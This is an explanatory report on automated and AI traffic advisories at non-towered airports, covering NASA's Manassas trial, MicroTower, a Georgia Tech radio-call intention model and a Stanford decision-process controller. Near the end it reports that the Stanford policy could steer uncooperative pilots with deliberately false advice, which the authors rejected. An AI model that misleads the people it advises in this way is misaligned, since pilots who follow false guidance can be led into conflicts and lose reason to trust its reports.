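For 90 minutes twice a day, staff recorded every traffic report and checked it against the radar or what human spotters could see. They verified 95% of the reports. Another 2% were false tracks from large earth-moving machines that were building a second runway, 1% involved aircraft that the system lost on final approach, 1% were late reports of departures, and 1% were unverified for other reasons.

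The 95% figure describes only the reports that the system gave. It does not measure how many aircraft the system left out, and 20% of the pilots who returned a questionnaire said they had seen traffic that it had not reported. These figures are compatible because a pilot could hear dozens of correct reports and still see one aircraft that the system missed. Some of the missed aircraft may have been outside radar coverage. Omissions matter more for safety than false tracks, but the trial did not establish how common omissions were.

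The system worked normally on two very hazy occasions, but rain was another limitation. In light to moderate rain, the system sometimes produced so many false targets that staff turned off the traffic reports. Software that deleted reports only from the rainy area worked well when the thunderstorms were isolated.

The system's spoken reports also lagged the traffic by 7 to 18 seconds because of slow radar updates, the time needed to read out a report and the way the software handled missed detections. An aircraft at 90 knots covers about 0.2 to 0.45 nautical miles in that time, so the reports often placed an aircraft on the leg it had just left. New users complained about this, but regular users said it was not a problem because they looked on the next leg if they did not find the aircraft on the reported one.

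That works only as long as the other aircraft is flying the pattern normally. The Cessna 340 at Watsonville was flying fast enough that an 18-second delay would have put it nearly a mile from its reported position. Parks and Haidt thought a second radar receiver could cut the delay to between three and seven seconds.

One hundred pilots returned questionnaires, and 42% of them had more than 1,000 flight hours. Of the respondents, 87.5% preferred the system to self-announcement. This is strong evidence that pilots liked the system, at least those who used it and replied. There is little evidence here that it made them safer, because NASA did not compare how pilots flew with and without it.

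Although 95% of the pilots could identify themselves in the reports, 54% could not find all the other aircraft. Of that 54%, most had found every aircraft that might conflict with them, but 14% had not. If everyone answered the question, about 8% of all the pilots knew of possibly conflicting traffic and could not find it. More than half of the pilots had heard reports of at least four other aircraft, which is a lot to look for while flying a circuit. NASA did not ask how many aircraft the same pilots could find using self-announcements alone, so it is unclear whether they did better or worse with the system.

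### Fewer calls from pilots

Pilots used the UNICOM channel much less while the system was broadcasting. Staff noticed this when they stopped the broadcasts for short periods to store tracking data and pilots went back to announcing themselves. The difference was obvious to anyone monitoring the frequency, but nobody measured it. Because the calls resumed when the broadcasts stopped, the quiet was probably not just a lull in traffic.

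There are two plausible explanations. Pilots may have decided that they no longer needed to announce a position that the system was already reporting. Or they may have been unable to announce it because they had only one radio and the system used a separate channel. Parks and Haidt suggest a separate channel when they write of pilots tuning to the broadcast and of finding extra channels for it, but they do not say which explanation is right. Broadcasting on the CTAF would let pilots with one radio hear the system and announce their positions, but some might still decide that they did not need to announce them.

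Either way, other pilots lost information that the radar could not replace. The unfavorable comments on the questionnaires were about either the delay or not knowing what other pilots intended to do. A pilot waiting to depart needs to know whether the pilot of an arriving aircraft will stop, take off again or go around, and "One aircraft on final" does not include that information.

A worse problem could also arise if pilots stop making radio calls because the system is there. Those calls can ordinarily alert others to an aircraft that the radar misses, so the system would have weakened a safeguard against its own mistakes. Other pilots would then get no warning of that aircraft from either the system or the radio.

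Parks and Haidt treated the quieter channel as a benefit, because more airports could then share a UNICOM frequency. A developer today should treat it as a side effect and measure it by counting calls per takeoff or landing with the system on and off. The messages could also leave pilots more to do. For example, a report that ends by asking for intentions might bring back some of the calls, although the Manassas trial did not try this.

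### Two sources, two runways

The other warning from Manassas concerns the simplest kind of message, which runway to use. NASA's software chose the favored runway based on the wind, the runways that the airport allowed and the one already in use. The airport had agreed to tell anyone who asked for the runway on the UNICOM to listen to the automated broadcast. Twice, someone announced a different runway on the UNICOM instead. Both times, two aircraft tried to land in opposite directions at the same time, and staff had to make announcements to divert them.

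Before the trial, a pilot who asked which runway to use could get an answer only from the UNICOM operator. The operator may have had a good reason for the choice, but two sensible answers that conflicted were enough to set up a head-on encounter.

On one occasion, in light, variable wind, the software changed the favored runway three times in five minutes, and several aircraft taxied back and forth as it did. NASA had designed the changes to be gradual, with at least a minute between announcing a new runway and making it the favored one, but the number of runways had affected the calculation in a way nobody expected. Eighteen percent of pilots experienced a runway change, and half of them called it dangerous or confusing.

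Pilots today have more sources that might disagree, including a weather station, a person on the UNICOM and an app that calculates the best runway from the wind. It would be safer for an advisory system to report the wind and the recent landings separately: "Wind three two zero at four. Last two landings, runway one six." The pilot then knows that recent traffic has not been using the runway the wind favors. An airport that installs such a system also needs a firm rule about who announces the runway when people and software disagree.

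### Automated UNICOM and MicroTower

Automated advice did reach airports, mostly in a more modest form. In January 1996, the FCC, which regulates US radio use, proposed letting UNICOM stations operate unattended (*Notice of Proposed Rule Making*, 1996). It was responding to a petition from Potomac Aviation Technology Corporation, which wanted to sell such stations.

An automated UNICOM offers weather, airport information and a radio check, according to PilotsCafe's *Automated UNICOM*. Answering only on request avoids filling the channel with repeats, but it doesn't help a pilot who doesn't ask. It also spares pilots from waiting for the next report, as some did at Manassas on hazy days, when they circled for almost two minutes before learning which runway to use. A pilot who gets no reply to a radio check has a reason to suspect the radio or the frequency.

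Potomac Aviation's MicroTower, a solar-powered weather station on a pole that listens and speaks on the airport's existing frequency, goes further. Potomac Aviation advertises it as having "the mind of a pilot" and says it is aware of nearby aircraft, understands radio communications and provides "tower-like services". KITPLANES also says it gives brief traffic advisories, and AVweb's video *Potomac Aviation’s MicroTower* demonstrates the system. None of these sources tests whether the traffic messages are correct.

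The best outside account of MicroTower is AOPA's *AI airport weather stations may yet proliferate*. A unit costs roughly $100,000 to buy and install, compared with about $650,000 for an FAA-certified weather station. Airports and other customers have bought about 200, nearly half of them overseas. South Dakota bought 29, and 24 were still working after 20 years. After the FAA withdrew its approval of MicroTower's weather reports, the state had replaced the other five with certified stations to meet commercial operators' needs.

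This is good evidence that the equipment lasts. There is much less evidence on the traffic advice. One pilot told AOPA that MicroTower detects aircraft in the pattern and announces whether they are landing on one runway or using crossing runways. The article includes no count of the aircraft it missed or the positions it got wrong. NASA's staff did keep such a count in 1980, at least for positions.

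Which aircraft a system can report depends on how it detects them. The main design in the patent described above receives signals from aircraft transponders, so it would miss an aircraft without one, which the old radar at Manassas could have detected. The patent's sample emergency message is about an accident at Potomac Airfield, the Maryland airport where MicroTower's inventor was based, but the patent does not show what the units on sale contain.

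In a testimonial on the company's website, a recreational pilot with 70 hours, who learned to fly at an airport with MicroTower, writes that radioing ahead elsewhere in the hope of finding someone "seems antiquated and makes me uncomfortable." This suggests that some students may also get little practice at managing without the system, though one pilot's comment cannot show how often that happens.

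### AI products in the cockpit

In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) found more than a dozen companies working on AI-related products for aircraft, but few of the products reported in 2026 deal with traffic at non-towered airports.

The nearest product is probably AvTraffic, an iPad app that gives visual and audible alerts about possible conflicts. According to its maker's listing, it combines ADS-B with several other sources, including a network that tracks gliders, so it can give a pilot both traffic positions and hazard warnings near a non-towered airport. The listing does not mention radio calls, so the pilot would still have to learn other pilots' intentions from the CTAF. Daedalean's PilotEye, which Siff covers, uses cameras to detect hazards, which could help with aircraft that broadcast nothing, as long as the cameras can see them.

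Several other products transcribe controllers' speech. Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes a widely used flight app, is adding Zee, an AI model from the air taxi company Archer Aviation. Zee will transcribe controllers' instructions so that pilots can check what they heard, Daleo (2026) reported in November in *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile*. AvNav offers live transcripts of air traffic control alongside an ADS-B traffic display. Airhart Aeronautics sells a $49,900 set of cockpit equipment that also transcribes controllers and scores the pilot's proficiency, according to Herr (2026) in a sponsored article, *A Look at the First ‘Context-Aware’ Avionics Platform for GA*.

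Transcripts of radio calls could become useful on a CTAF, where a pilot might want to reread "ten miles east, straight in" a minute after hearing it. But the important calls there come from many pilots with different habits and radios, so a developer should not assume that a system that transcribes controllers accurately will do as well with pilots.

ForeFlight's ClearNOTAMs has even less to do with traffic. According to iPad Pilot News' *ForeFlight Introduces ClearNOTAMs*, it rewrites official notices in plain English, so a pilot may learn from it that a runway is closed but not that another aircraft is landing on it. Merlin's system can fly the aircraft itself, and when it does, it is not advisory. It flew an approach and landing with a CNN reporter on board (CNN, 2026).

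In the most careful pilot study among these projects, 24 US Air Force test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 with and without an AI assistant, according to FlightGlobal. The researchers wanted to measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of unclear system failures. Stanford (2026), whose researchers ran the study with the Air Force, said the results were still under analysis. Even good results would not show that an assistant helps a pilot find another aircraft on the base leg, which is a different problem.

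Research on inferring pilots' intentions comes closer to providing what was missing at Manassas. AVweb's *Autonomous Aircraft Tune In To CTAF* describes a system that transcribes radio calls, infers each pilot's intentions and combines them with aircraft tracks. On recordings from a non-towered airport in Pennsylvania, adding the calls to the tracks reduced the average error in predicting an aircraft's path from nearly a kilometer to about 400 meters. The system depends on pilots continuing to make those calls.

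## Supplying traffic positions and radio calls

A system needs the other aircraft's position and speed to announce "traffic three-mile final, one eight zero knots." ADS-B, radar or cameras can supply both for the aircraft they detect. Reporting what the other pilot plans to do next is harder, because the system usually has to interpret the calls on the CTAF and work out who made them.

### What each source detects

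| Source | What it detects | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B Out | Position, altitude, ground speed and usually identity, as broadcast by the aircraft | Up to 2 seconds, with a new broadcast every second | Aircraft without the equipment |
| Transponder replies, relayed from FAA radar | Aircraft with a transponder | At least one turn of the radar antenna | Aircraft without a transponder or below radar coverage |
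| Radar reflections | Aircraft that transmit nothing, as well as those that do | At Manassas, 7 to 18 seconds before pilots heard the report | Call signs, and aircraft lost in rain or ground clutter |
| Cameras | Aircraft large enough to show up in the image | Image processing time | Aircraft behind trees, haze or cloud, and usually call signs |

ADS-B is the best source when an aircraft has it. Under eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, the equipment must send each position within two seconds of measuring it and leave no more than 0.6 seconds of that delay uncorrected. An aircraft at 180 knots covers about 180 feet in 0.6 seconds. The broadcast includes ground speed, so a system can calculate the time to the runway, the information missing at Watsonville.

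ADS-B equipment broadcasts the altitude an altimeter would show at a standard pressure setting, so an advisory system needs to correct it using the local setting. Without that correction, the system could place an aircraft a few hundred feet above or below its true height. ADS-B also depends on GPS, so interference could degrade every track at once. Aircraft broadcast how reliable their position is, but they are allowed up to 12 seconds to report a change in reliability, and a system could announce bad positions during that time.

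Transponder replies are harder for a small airport to use. An ordinary reply contains a code and usually an altitude, but no position, which a radar works out from the reply's direction and timing. The FAA relays radar tracks to pilots through a free service called TIS-B. According to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an aircraft that does not broadcast ADS-B Out can only pick up transmissions meant for others, so it receives incomplete traffic information.

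A receiver on an airport roof would probably have the same problem. It can show an aircraft with a transponder but no ADS-B Out only if the FAA's radar detects that aircraft at pattern altitude and another aircraft with the right equipment is close enough to trigger the TIS-B relay. The FAA (2014) gave the limits as 15 nautical miles horizontally and 3,500 feet vertically. If the only two aircraft in the pattern both lack ADS-B Out, the receiver may show neither. TIS-B can still fill some gaps. *Predicting Like A Pilot* (2021) used 111 days of recordings from a non-towered airport, and these include relayed tracks of aircraft without ADS-B Out.

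ADS-B uses two radio frequencies, and an airport receiver should cover both. A cockpit receiver that covers only one depends on FAA ground stations to repeat broadcasts from the other, and terrain can block those stations' signals at low altitude. According to the FAA's *ADS-B FAQ*, airports outside the coverage area can pay to extend it, as Truckee did.

Radar reflections and camera images do not include call signs, so a system that relies on them will struggle to match a radio call to an aircraft. They are more useful for checking whether the ADS-B data is missing any aircraft.

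### How many aircraft are missing

About 160,000 US general aviation aircraft had ADS-B Out on January 1, 2026, according to Viola. The FAA's activity survey counted 213,756 active general aviation aircraft in 2024 (Wood 2026, *GA: Doing More With Less*). These figures suggest that about three quarters of the fleet has ADS-B Out and roughly 54,000 aircraft do not, though the counts come from different years and may not cover exactly the same aircraft. The FAA estimated in a filing on omb.report that 57,000 aircraft were still without it, but that figure may date from 2020.

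The national share does not reliably predict the share at any one airport, because the FAA requires ADS-B Out mainly in the airspace around busy airports, within 30 nautical miles of the largest ones, and at and above 10,000 feet. A non-towered airport near a big city may have few aircraft without ADS-B Out, but a pilot at a rural airport who never enters that airspace does not have to install it.

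Aircraft originally certified without an electrical system, including balloons and gliders, are exempt from the ADS-B requirement even within most of the 30-mile zone. According to an FAA interpretation, adding a battery or an electric starter later does not end the exemption. Some of these aircraft, like the Piper Cub in the earlier incident reports, are also among the most likely to have no radio. A system that combines ADS-B with radio calls therefore tends to lack both sources for the same aircraft, which becomes more dangerous if pilots come to rely on the system. A developer should have people or cameras count every aircraft at a trial airport for a few weeks and compare that count with the ADS-B tracks.

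New legislation may not help much with aircraft that don't appear on traffic displays. Congress has agreed to require airliners and other civilian aircraft to carry equipment that helps pilots locate nearby traffic, according to Associated Press' *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). But as Daleo describes it, the mandate would require ADS-B In only on flights that already have to broadcast ADS-B Out, so more pilots would have a display, but the same aircraft would be missing from it. Lawmakers had not settled the military provisions as of November 20.

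Many pilots already have such a display. Viola cites FAA figures showing that between 143,170 and 158,358 general aviation aircraft have ADS-B In installed, not counting portable receivers. Portable transmitters for aircraft that cannot practically carry installed equipment would do more to supply the missing traffic positions. The FAA already has a standard for low-power devices of this kind, but carrying one is voluntary.

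### From a radio call to a predicted position

Sundhar Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues at Georgia Tech built the radio system mentioned earlier, which infers pilots' intentions from their calls, so that autonomous aircraft could predict where human pilots were going. They presented their paper, *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*, at ICRA, a robotics conference, in June 2026. According to AVweb, they also suggested using similar software to flag conflicts.

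Suppose the pilot of a Piper Cherokee, three miles south of Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport in Pennsylvania, announces that the aircraft is entering left downwind for Runway 8. The system first transcribes the call with gpt-4o-transcribe, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. Along with the audio, the model receives a list of nearby aircraft and local information such as the airport's name, its runway numbers, common radio terms and 50 example calls that people have labeled.

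A language model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, then matches the call to an aircraft on the list. The list gives each candidate's tail number from ADS-B, its manufacturer and model names from an FAA database, and its distance and direction from the airport. The names are necessary because pilots rarely give a full tail number. The pilot of N123AB might say "Cessna 23AB" or just "Skyhawk". Some ADS-B units let a pilot broadcast a temporary random address instead of the aircraft's own, and the database would not help in that case. If the language model can't determine which aircraft called, it is supposed to output "Unknown".

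Next, the language model labels the call with one of a fixed set of intentions, 16 in total for an airport with a single runway. Each end of the runway has five: taking off, landing, and entering the crosswind, downwind or base leg. Four more are for leaving the area to the north, east, south or west, one is for other intentions, and one is for calls with too little information. The Cherokee is labelled "entering downwind, Runway 8" until its next call. After ten minutes without a call, the label becomes "unknown".

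The labels leave out details such as distance. At Watsonville, the Cessna 340's ten-mile and three-mile calls would presumably both have become "landing, Runway 20", so the system would have had to get the distance from the track. There is also no label for going around, which an advisory system would need. Such a call might end up under "other intentions", which in practice contains mostly ground movements that don't conflict with aircraft in the air. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* instead uses a language model to judge safety directly from transcripts and weather reports.

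The Georgia Tech system then combines the label with the last 11 seconds of the aircraft's track. One neural network summarizes the track as 256 numbers, and another component represents the label as 64 numbers. From these, the system calculates 15 regions where the aircraft might be two minutes later, each with a center, a spread and a probability. In symbols, the probability of a future position **g** is

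$$p(\mathbf{g})=\sum_{k=1}^{15}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{g};\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where each $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell-shaped distribution with center $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$, and the weights $\pi_k$ add up to one. An aircraft on downwind might have one region near the runway, in case it turns soon, and another farther out, in case it extends the leg.

The system predicts each aircraft's position without considering the others. The researchers assume that pilots' calls already reflect the traffic around them. That is often true, but a pilot who extends downwind to follow another aircraft may announce it late or not at all.

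### How often it understands the call

The researchers tested the first three steps on 250 recorded calls, comparing the results with transcripts and labels made by people. The recordings came from *TartanAviation* (Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues, 2024), a public collection recorded with equipment inside the boundaries of airports with and without towers. It contains 3.1 million images, 3,374 hours of radio speech and 661 days of ADS-B tracks.

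| Measure | With local information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 34% | 61% |
| Correct speaker | 94.8% | 63.6% |
| Correct intention | 82.8% | 32.8% |

The word error rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Even at a rate of 34%, many of the errors are harmless. For example, the software can drop "traffic" and misspell the airport's name but still recognize a Cherokee entering downwind. Local information helped most with pilots' intentions, which the system got right about two and a half times as often with it as without it.

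An advisory that names an aircraft and its intention is correct only if both are right. The system identified the speaker correctly in 237 of the 250 calls and the intention in 207. It got both right in somewhere between 194 calls (77.6%), if the two kinds of error never occurred together, and 207 calls (82.8%), if every call with the wrong speaker also had the wrong intention. It therefore got at least one wrong in 17% to 22% of the calls, which would be 10 to 13 calls an hour on a frequency with 60 calls an hour.

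The 82.8% does not distinguish between minor errors and dangerous ones. Labeling a landing call "insufficient information" loses useful information, but labeling it as a landing on the opposite end of the runway could cause a dangerous advisory. Newer speech and language models may do better than the ones in this test, but a developer would have to measure that on CTAF recordings.

### What a wrong match would do

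Suppose the Apache is on left downwind for Runway 17 at Strawn, with two Cessna Skyhawks nearby. One is four miles north of the runway on a straight-in approach, and the other is three miles west and leaving. The pilot on the straight-in approach says, "Skyhawk, four-mile straight-in final, runway one seven," but the system attributes the call to the Skyhawk that is leaving. It then announces, "Cessna three miles west, landing runway one seven."

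The Apache's pilot looks west for a Skyhawk that is flying away, while the straight-in Skyhawk approaches from the north. Pilots who heard the original call might notice the contradiction, but those who missed it, whom the system is supposed to help, have no reason to doubt the advisory. The system also has to predict the straight-in Skyhawk's path without its stated intention. In the Georgia Tech design, the departing Skyhawk could keep the wrong label for up to ten minutes.

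A report based only on ADS-B, such as "Traffic four miles north, one two zero knots," would still have been correct. This is a good reason to keep positions separate from inferred intentions, and to announce an intention only if the position in the call agrees with the track. That check would catch the error at Strawn, because an aircraft three miles west is not on a four-mile final from the north. It would not catch a mix-up between two Skyhawks flying close together. It would also reject a correct match if the pilot said "east" instead of "west", an error a reader raised in response to Niles, in *Drones Might Use Radio Calls for Separation at Non-Towered Airports*. Even then, reporting only the position is better.

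Niles also pointed out that the researchers did not mention aircraft without radios. If such an aircraft has ADS-B Out, the method can still predict its path from the track, using the "unknown" label. The system cannot detect an aircraft that has neither a radio nor ADS-B Out.

An aircraft with a radio but no ADS-B Out may be the most difficult case. The system receives the call, but the aircraft is not on its list. The language model should answer "Unknown", but it might choose a similar aircraft that is on the list, and the system would then attach a real report to the wrong position. If the model correctly answers "Unknown" and there is no track near the reported position, the system has evidence of an aircraft that its sensors have missed. For a pilot reporting three miles south, it could announce "Traffic reported three miles south, position not confirmed."

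### How accurate the predictions are

The Georgia Tech researchers ran their main test of predicted positions on one week of recordings from Pittsburgh-Butler with complete audio and tracks. Their model's predictions for two minutes ahead were off by an average of 0.49 kilometers, compared with 1.39 kilometers for TrajAirNet, an earlier model from *Predicting Like A Pilot* that does not use radio calls. A quarter of the Georgia Tech model's errors were larger than 0.58 kilometers.

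An error of 0.49 kilometers is about 1,600 feet, or ten seconds of flight at 90 knots. The researchers cite a proposed minimum separation of 1,500 feet for autonomous aircraft near airports. The average error is already slightly larger than that, and a hazard warning depends on predictions for two aircraft.

The real error in use would almost certainly be larger because of how the researchers calculated it. For each aircraft, the system drew ten predicted positions, and the researchers counted only the one closest to where the aircraft ended up:

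$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\min_{j=1,\dots,10}\lVert \mathbf{g}_a-\hat{\mathbf{g}}_{a,j}\rVert,$$

where $n$ is the number of aircraft, $\mathbf{g}_a$ is the actual position of aircraft $a$ and $\hat{\mathbf{g}}_{a,j}$ is the $j$th prediction for it. Suppose five predictions have an aircraft turning base and five have it continuing on downwind. One of the five will probably be close whichever way the pilot goes, so the score is good even though the system had no idea which would happen. A live system cannot choose the best of its ten predictions, because it has to speak before the aircraft gets there.

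This measure is common in research on predicting movement, and it makes the comparison with TrajAirNet fair. But a developer needs other tests, such as the error of the single most likely prediction. It would also help to know whether the probabilities are reliable. For example, aircraft should turn to base in about a fifth of the cases where the system gives that turn a 20% chance.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the radio calls. When the researchers trained a version of the model without intention labels, the error rose by about 0.6 kilometers. When they kept the original model and shuffled the labels among aircraft, it rose by only 0.16 kilometers. Aircraft with an "unknown" intention had an average error of 0.58 kilometers, only 0.1 kilometers more than the rest.

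These results don't necessarily conflict. Shuffling can give an aircraft the right label by chance, and aircraft with unknown intentions may be flying simpler paths. The researchers also call the 0.16 a "best-of-N" error and the 0.6 a "sampled" error, so the two may be different measures. All three results suggest radio calls help, but 0.6 kilometers is the most favorable estimate.

Radio calls would probably add less to warnings given closer to the event. The system's errors grew as it predicted further ahead, and they grew faster without radio calls. At Watsonville, the most useful warning would have come about a minute before the collision, when the track alone might have been nearly as informative as the track and radio calls together.

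Another model, GooDFlight, does better without using radio calls. Its reported errors are 0.40 and 0.48 kilometers on two other weeks of data from the same airport, compared with 0.71 and 0.69 for the Georgia Tech system. The Georgia Tech researchers could not run GooDFlight because its code is not public. They suggest that adding radio calls might improve it, which is plausible but untested. There is good evidence that radio calls improve one model, but a developer who only wants the lowest prediction error might do better to start with GooDFlight's approach.

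Even then, a pilot gets more from a radio call than from a predicted position two minutes ahead, because a label such as "landing" or "departing to the north" describes the other pilot's plan more directly. The 82.8% accuracy in predicting intentions may therefore matter more for an advisory system than the error in predicted positions.

All these prediction results come from one airport. The intention labels depend on its runways, the 50 example calls reflect how pilots speak there, and the model learned its paths from local traffic. For an airport with crossing runways, right-hand patterns or many gliders, a developer would need to write new labels and examples and retrain the prediction model. The results also come from recordings, so they do not include the time needed to transcribe and interpret a call while the aircraft keeps moving.

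## Deciding when the system should speak

Even a correct message on the CTAF can do harm at the wrong moment. *Jarvis* (2026), a paper on speech agents for group conversations, points out that a spoken interruption displaces whoever might have spoken next. At an airport, that person could be a pilot announcing a go-around. But if the system stays silent, two pilots may remain unaware of each other.

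### A withheld alert at Ballina

A human controller in Brisbane faced this choice on September 16, 2021, while giving pilots advisory traffic information on the CTAF for Ballina Byron Gateway Airport in New South Wales. A Boeing 737 was approaching Runway 24 while a Cessna Caravan prepared to depart from Runway 06, the opposite end of the same runway. According to the ATSB's *Separation occurrence involving Boeing 737-8FE, VH-YIO and Cessna Caravan 208, VH-YMV* (2023), the controller told the Caravan's pilot about the 737 but did not say which runway it would land on. The pilot assumed it would land behind the Caravan, on Runway 06.

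The Caravan's pilot announced that the plane was entering the runway and rolling. The controller recognized the conflict but did not issue a safety alert, for fear of talking over the two crews. About 30 seconds later, the Caravan began its takeoff toward the 737, which was roughly four miles away. The 737's crew questioned the Caravan's pilot by radio and then broke off the approach. The aircraft came within about 0.9 nautical miles and 700 feet of each other.

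In hindsight, the alert was worth the airtime. The ATSB describes only one call during those 30 seconds, so there was probably time to say "Opposite direction traffic, 737, five-mile final, runway two four."

The controller's fear had some basis, though. In 2020, several people complained confidentially about Ballina's previous advisory service, a radio operator at the airport. The ATSB's *Frequency congestion at Ballina/Byron Gateway aerodrome contributing to frequency congestion* records their claim that the operator passed traffic information to every aircraft and vehicle that called, which often blocked pilots' own calls. The operator blamed the four airports sharing one frequency, and both explanations could be right.

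The Brisbane controllers' service, which replaced the radio operator, also had mixed results. Many operators told Australia's regulator, CASA, that the service had improved safety, but CASA's *Airspace Review of Ballina, New South Wales* (2022) concluded that it "may have inadvertently contributed to frequency congestion". CASA moved the neighboring airports to other frequencies in June 2022 and recommended making Ballina a controlled airport by June 2024.

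### How much airtime a message takes

A system that sends *r* six-second messages a minute occupies 6*r*/60 of the airtime. The table also shows what happens if four airports on one frequency each install the same system.

| Messages a minute | One airport | Four airports sharing a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| One every five minutes | 2% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3, the rate of NASA's traffic reports at Manassas | 30% | More than all of it |
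| 6 | 60% | More than all of it |

The percentage is also the chance that a pilot who wants to speak at a random moment will have to wait for the system to finish. At one message a minute, this happens one time in ten, and the average wait is three seconds. That is tolerable on a quiet frequency, but pilots' own calls already take up a lot of time. AOPA counts at least seven possible calls for one landing, and four more if the aircraft touches down and takes off again.

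Ten aircraft made 23 transmissions in the 138 seconds before a fatal midair collision described in Air Facts Journal. If each transmission lasted four seconds, together they filled 92 seconds. An advisory system sending one six-second message a minute would have used about 14 of the remaining 46 seconds. The NTSB listed both pilots' failure to monitor position reports as a contributing factor, and a system that added more reports could have made monitoring harder. But a well-timed warning to those two pilots might have been the most useful call on the frequency.

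Calls from other airports can also block calls that would alert pilots to a conflict. In a report published by General Aviation News (2021), a pilot turning downwind found another aircraft passing 100 to 150 feet below. The pilot attributed the conflict to blocked calls on the frequency, which many airports within 50 nautical miles shared. A developer therefore needs to measure how busy the whole frequency is, not just the traffic at one airport.

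### The Stanford controller

*Autonomous Air Traffic Control for Non-Towered Airports* (Mahboubi and Kochenderfer, 2015) presents an advisory controller, designed at Stanford University, that incurs a penalty for every message it sends. The paper describes the traffic pattern as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain results. The chances of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the action taken.

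The situation, or state, is the location of every aircraft. The model has 27 locations, including the taxi area, the runway and several parts of each leg. With four aircraft, there are 27⁴ = 531,441 possible states. A fifth aircraft would raise that to about 14 million, so this method would soon become impractical at a busy airport.

At each step, the system either stays silent or tells one aircraft where to go next. Suppose one aircraft is on the runway and another is about to turn crosswind. The system has five options: say nothing, tell the first aircraft to taxi clear or to climb out, or tell the second to turn left or right. It cannot tell an aircraft to leave the pattern.

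Every aircraft then moves. An aircraft the system has not addressed is equally likely to go to any of the locations it can reach next. An aircraft the system has addressed goes to the recommended location with probability α, the cooperation factor, and the remaining 1 − α is split equally among the other locations it can reach.

Departures are an exception, and here the model is closer to a towered airport. The probability that an aircraft in the taxi area enters the runway without being told to is only 1 − α per step, or 5% when α is 0.95.

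The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* consists entirely of costs:

$$R(s,a)=-1000\,c(s)-10\,w(s)-1000\,\beta\,m(a).$$

Here *c* is the number of collisions, defined as two aircraft in the same location outside the taxi, arrival and departure areas. The number of aircraft waiting in the taxi area is *w*, and penalizing it keeps the system from preventing collisions by grounding everyone. The value of *m* is 1 if the system speaks and 0 otherwise. β is the penalty for speaking as a fraction of the penalty for a collision, so a low β makes the system speak more often.

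To find the best action in every state, the researchers used value iteration. The computer starts by giving every state a value *U* of zero. It then goes through the states repeatedly, replacing each value with the best that any action can achieve:

$$U(s)\leftarrow\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+0.95\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s')\Big].$$

*T* is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*. The factor 0.95 makes costs count a little less with each step into the future. When the values stop changing, the computer records the best action for each state, and this list is the system's policy. The calculation took six minutes on one thread of a laptop-class processor.

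### One decision by hand

Suppose the Apache is just outside the pattern and will next either join downwind or wait one more step. A Cessna on crosswind is certain to turn onto the same part of downwind. This example is simpler than the Stanford model but uses its costs, with α at 0.95.

If the system says nothing, the Apache joins half the time. A collision one step ahead costs 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so the expected cost of silence is 475. If the system advises the Apache to wait, the chance that it joins anyway is 5%. The expected collision cost falls to 47.5, but the message adds its own cost. At β = 0.01, the message costs 10 and the total is 57.5, so the system should speak. At β = 0.5, the message costs 500 and the total is 547.5, so the system should stay silent.

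That calculation covers only the next step. In the Stanford model, two aircraft in the same location can move on together, and each further step together adds another 1,000 to the penalty. The table compares one step together with three steps together.

| Expected cost | Silence | Speak, β = 0.01 | Speak, β = 0.5 | Speak, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together for one step | 475 | 57.5 | 547.5 | 1,047.5 |
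| Together for three steps | 1,355 | 145.5 | 635.5 | 1,135.5 |

With three steps, speaking is better even at β = 1.0. It makes more sense to treat β as a setting that controls how much the system talks, and to choose its value by testing, than to take the numbers literally, because real aircraft collide only once and no one thinks a radio message is as bad as a collision.

### False advice for uncooperative pilots

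At α = 0, the Apache never does what the system recommends. Advice to wait would make it join downwind, where the Cessna will be, so the best policy is to advise it to join, which makes it wait. When the penalty for speaking was low, policies for wholly uncooperative pilots performed about as well in the simple simulation as policies for fully cooperative ones. The system could steer the uncooperative pilots by giving them false advice, which Mahboubi and Kochenderfer noted nobody would want in practice.

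A pilot who ignores advice differs from one who always does the opposite. When there are two choices, ignoring the advice corresponds to α = 0.5, because the pilot is equally likely to choose either one, as if the system had said nothing. Performance was worst at that value. If there is any penalty for speaking, the best policy in that case is to stay silent.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) has a better starting point for modeling partial cooperation. It assumes that people have their own way of making decisions, which they can use when they do not follow a recommendation. Under this assumption, a pilot who never follows advice would fly as if the system were silent, so false advice would not change what that pilot does.

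Even a better pilot model could misjudge whether a pilot will cooperate, so a developer should also forbid the system from recommending any move that it predicts will cause a conflict. Otherwise, a pilot who does cooperate could follow false advice into another aircraft.

### Why the most talkative policy did worse than silence

For each combination of α and β, the researchers first ran 20 simulations of 1,000 steps using the simple model. There were fewer collisions under policies that had the system speak more often. With highly cooperative pilots, halving the share of states in which the system spoke led to about ten times as many collisions. Even when speaking carried no penalty, the system spoke in only about 80% of states, because in the rest no aircraft had a choice of where to go.

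They then built a 3D simulation in which four aircraft flew at different speeds, averaging about 90 knots, and reached each leg at different times. Simulated pilots missed their turning points by random amounts, typically up to a few hundred feet. The system spoke either when an aircraft was about to change legs or every ten seconds, and waited for the pilot to act before speaking again. The choice of schedule made little difference.

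The researchers ran each policy 1,000 times with α at 0.95, stopping each run at the first NMAC or after 20 hours. They defined an NMAC as aircraft passing within about 500 feet horizontally "or" 100 feet vertically. They presumably meant "and", since aircraft at pattern altitude are nearly always within 100 feet of each other vertically.

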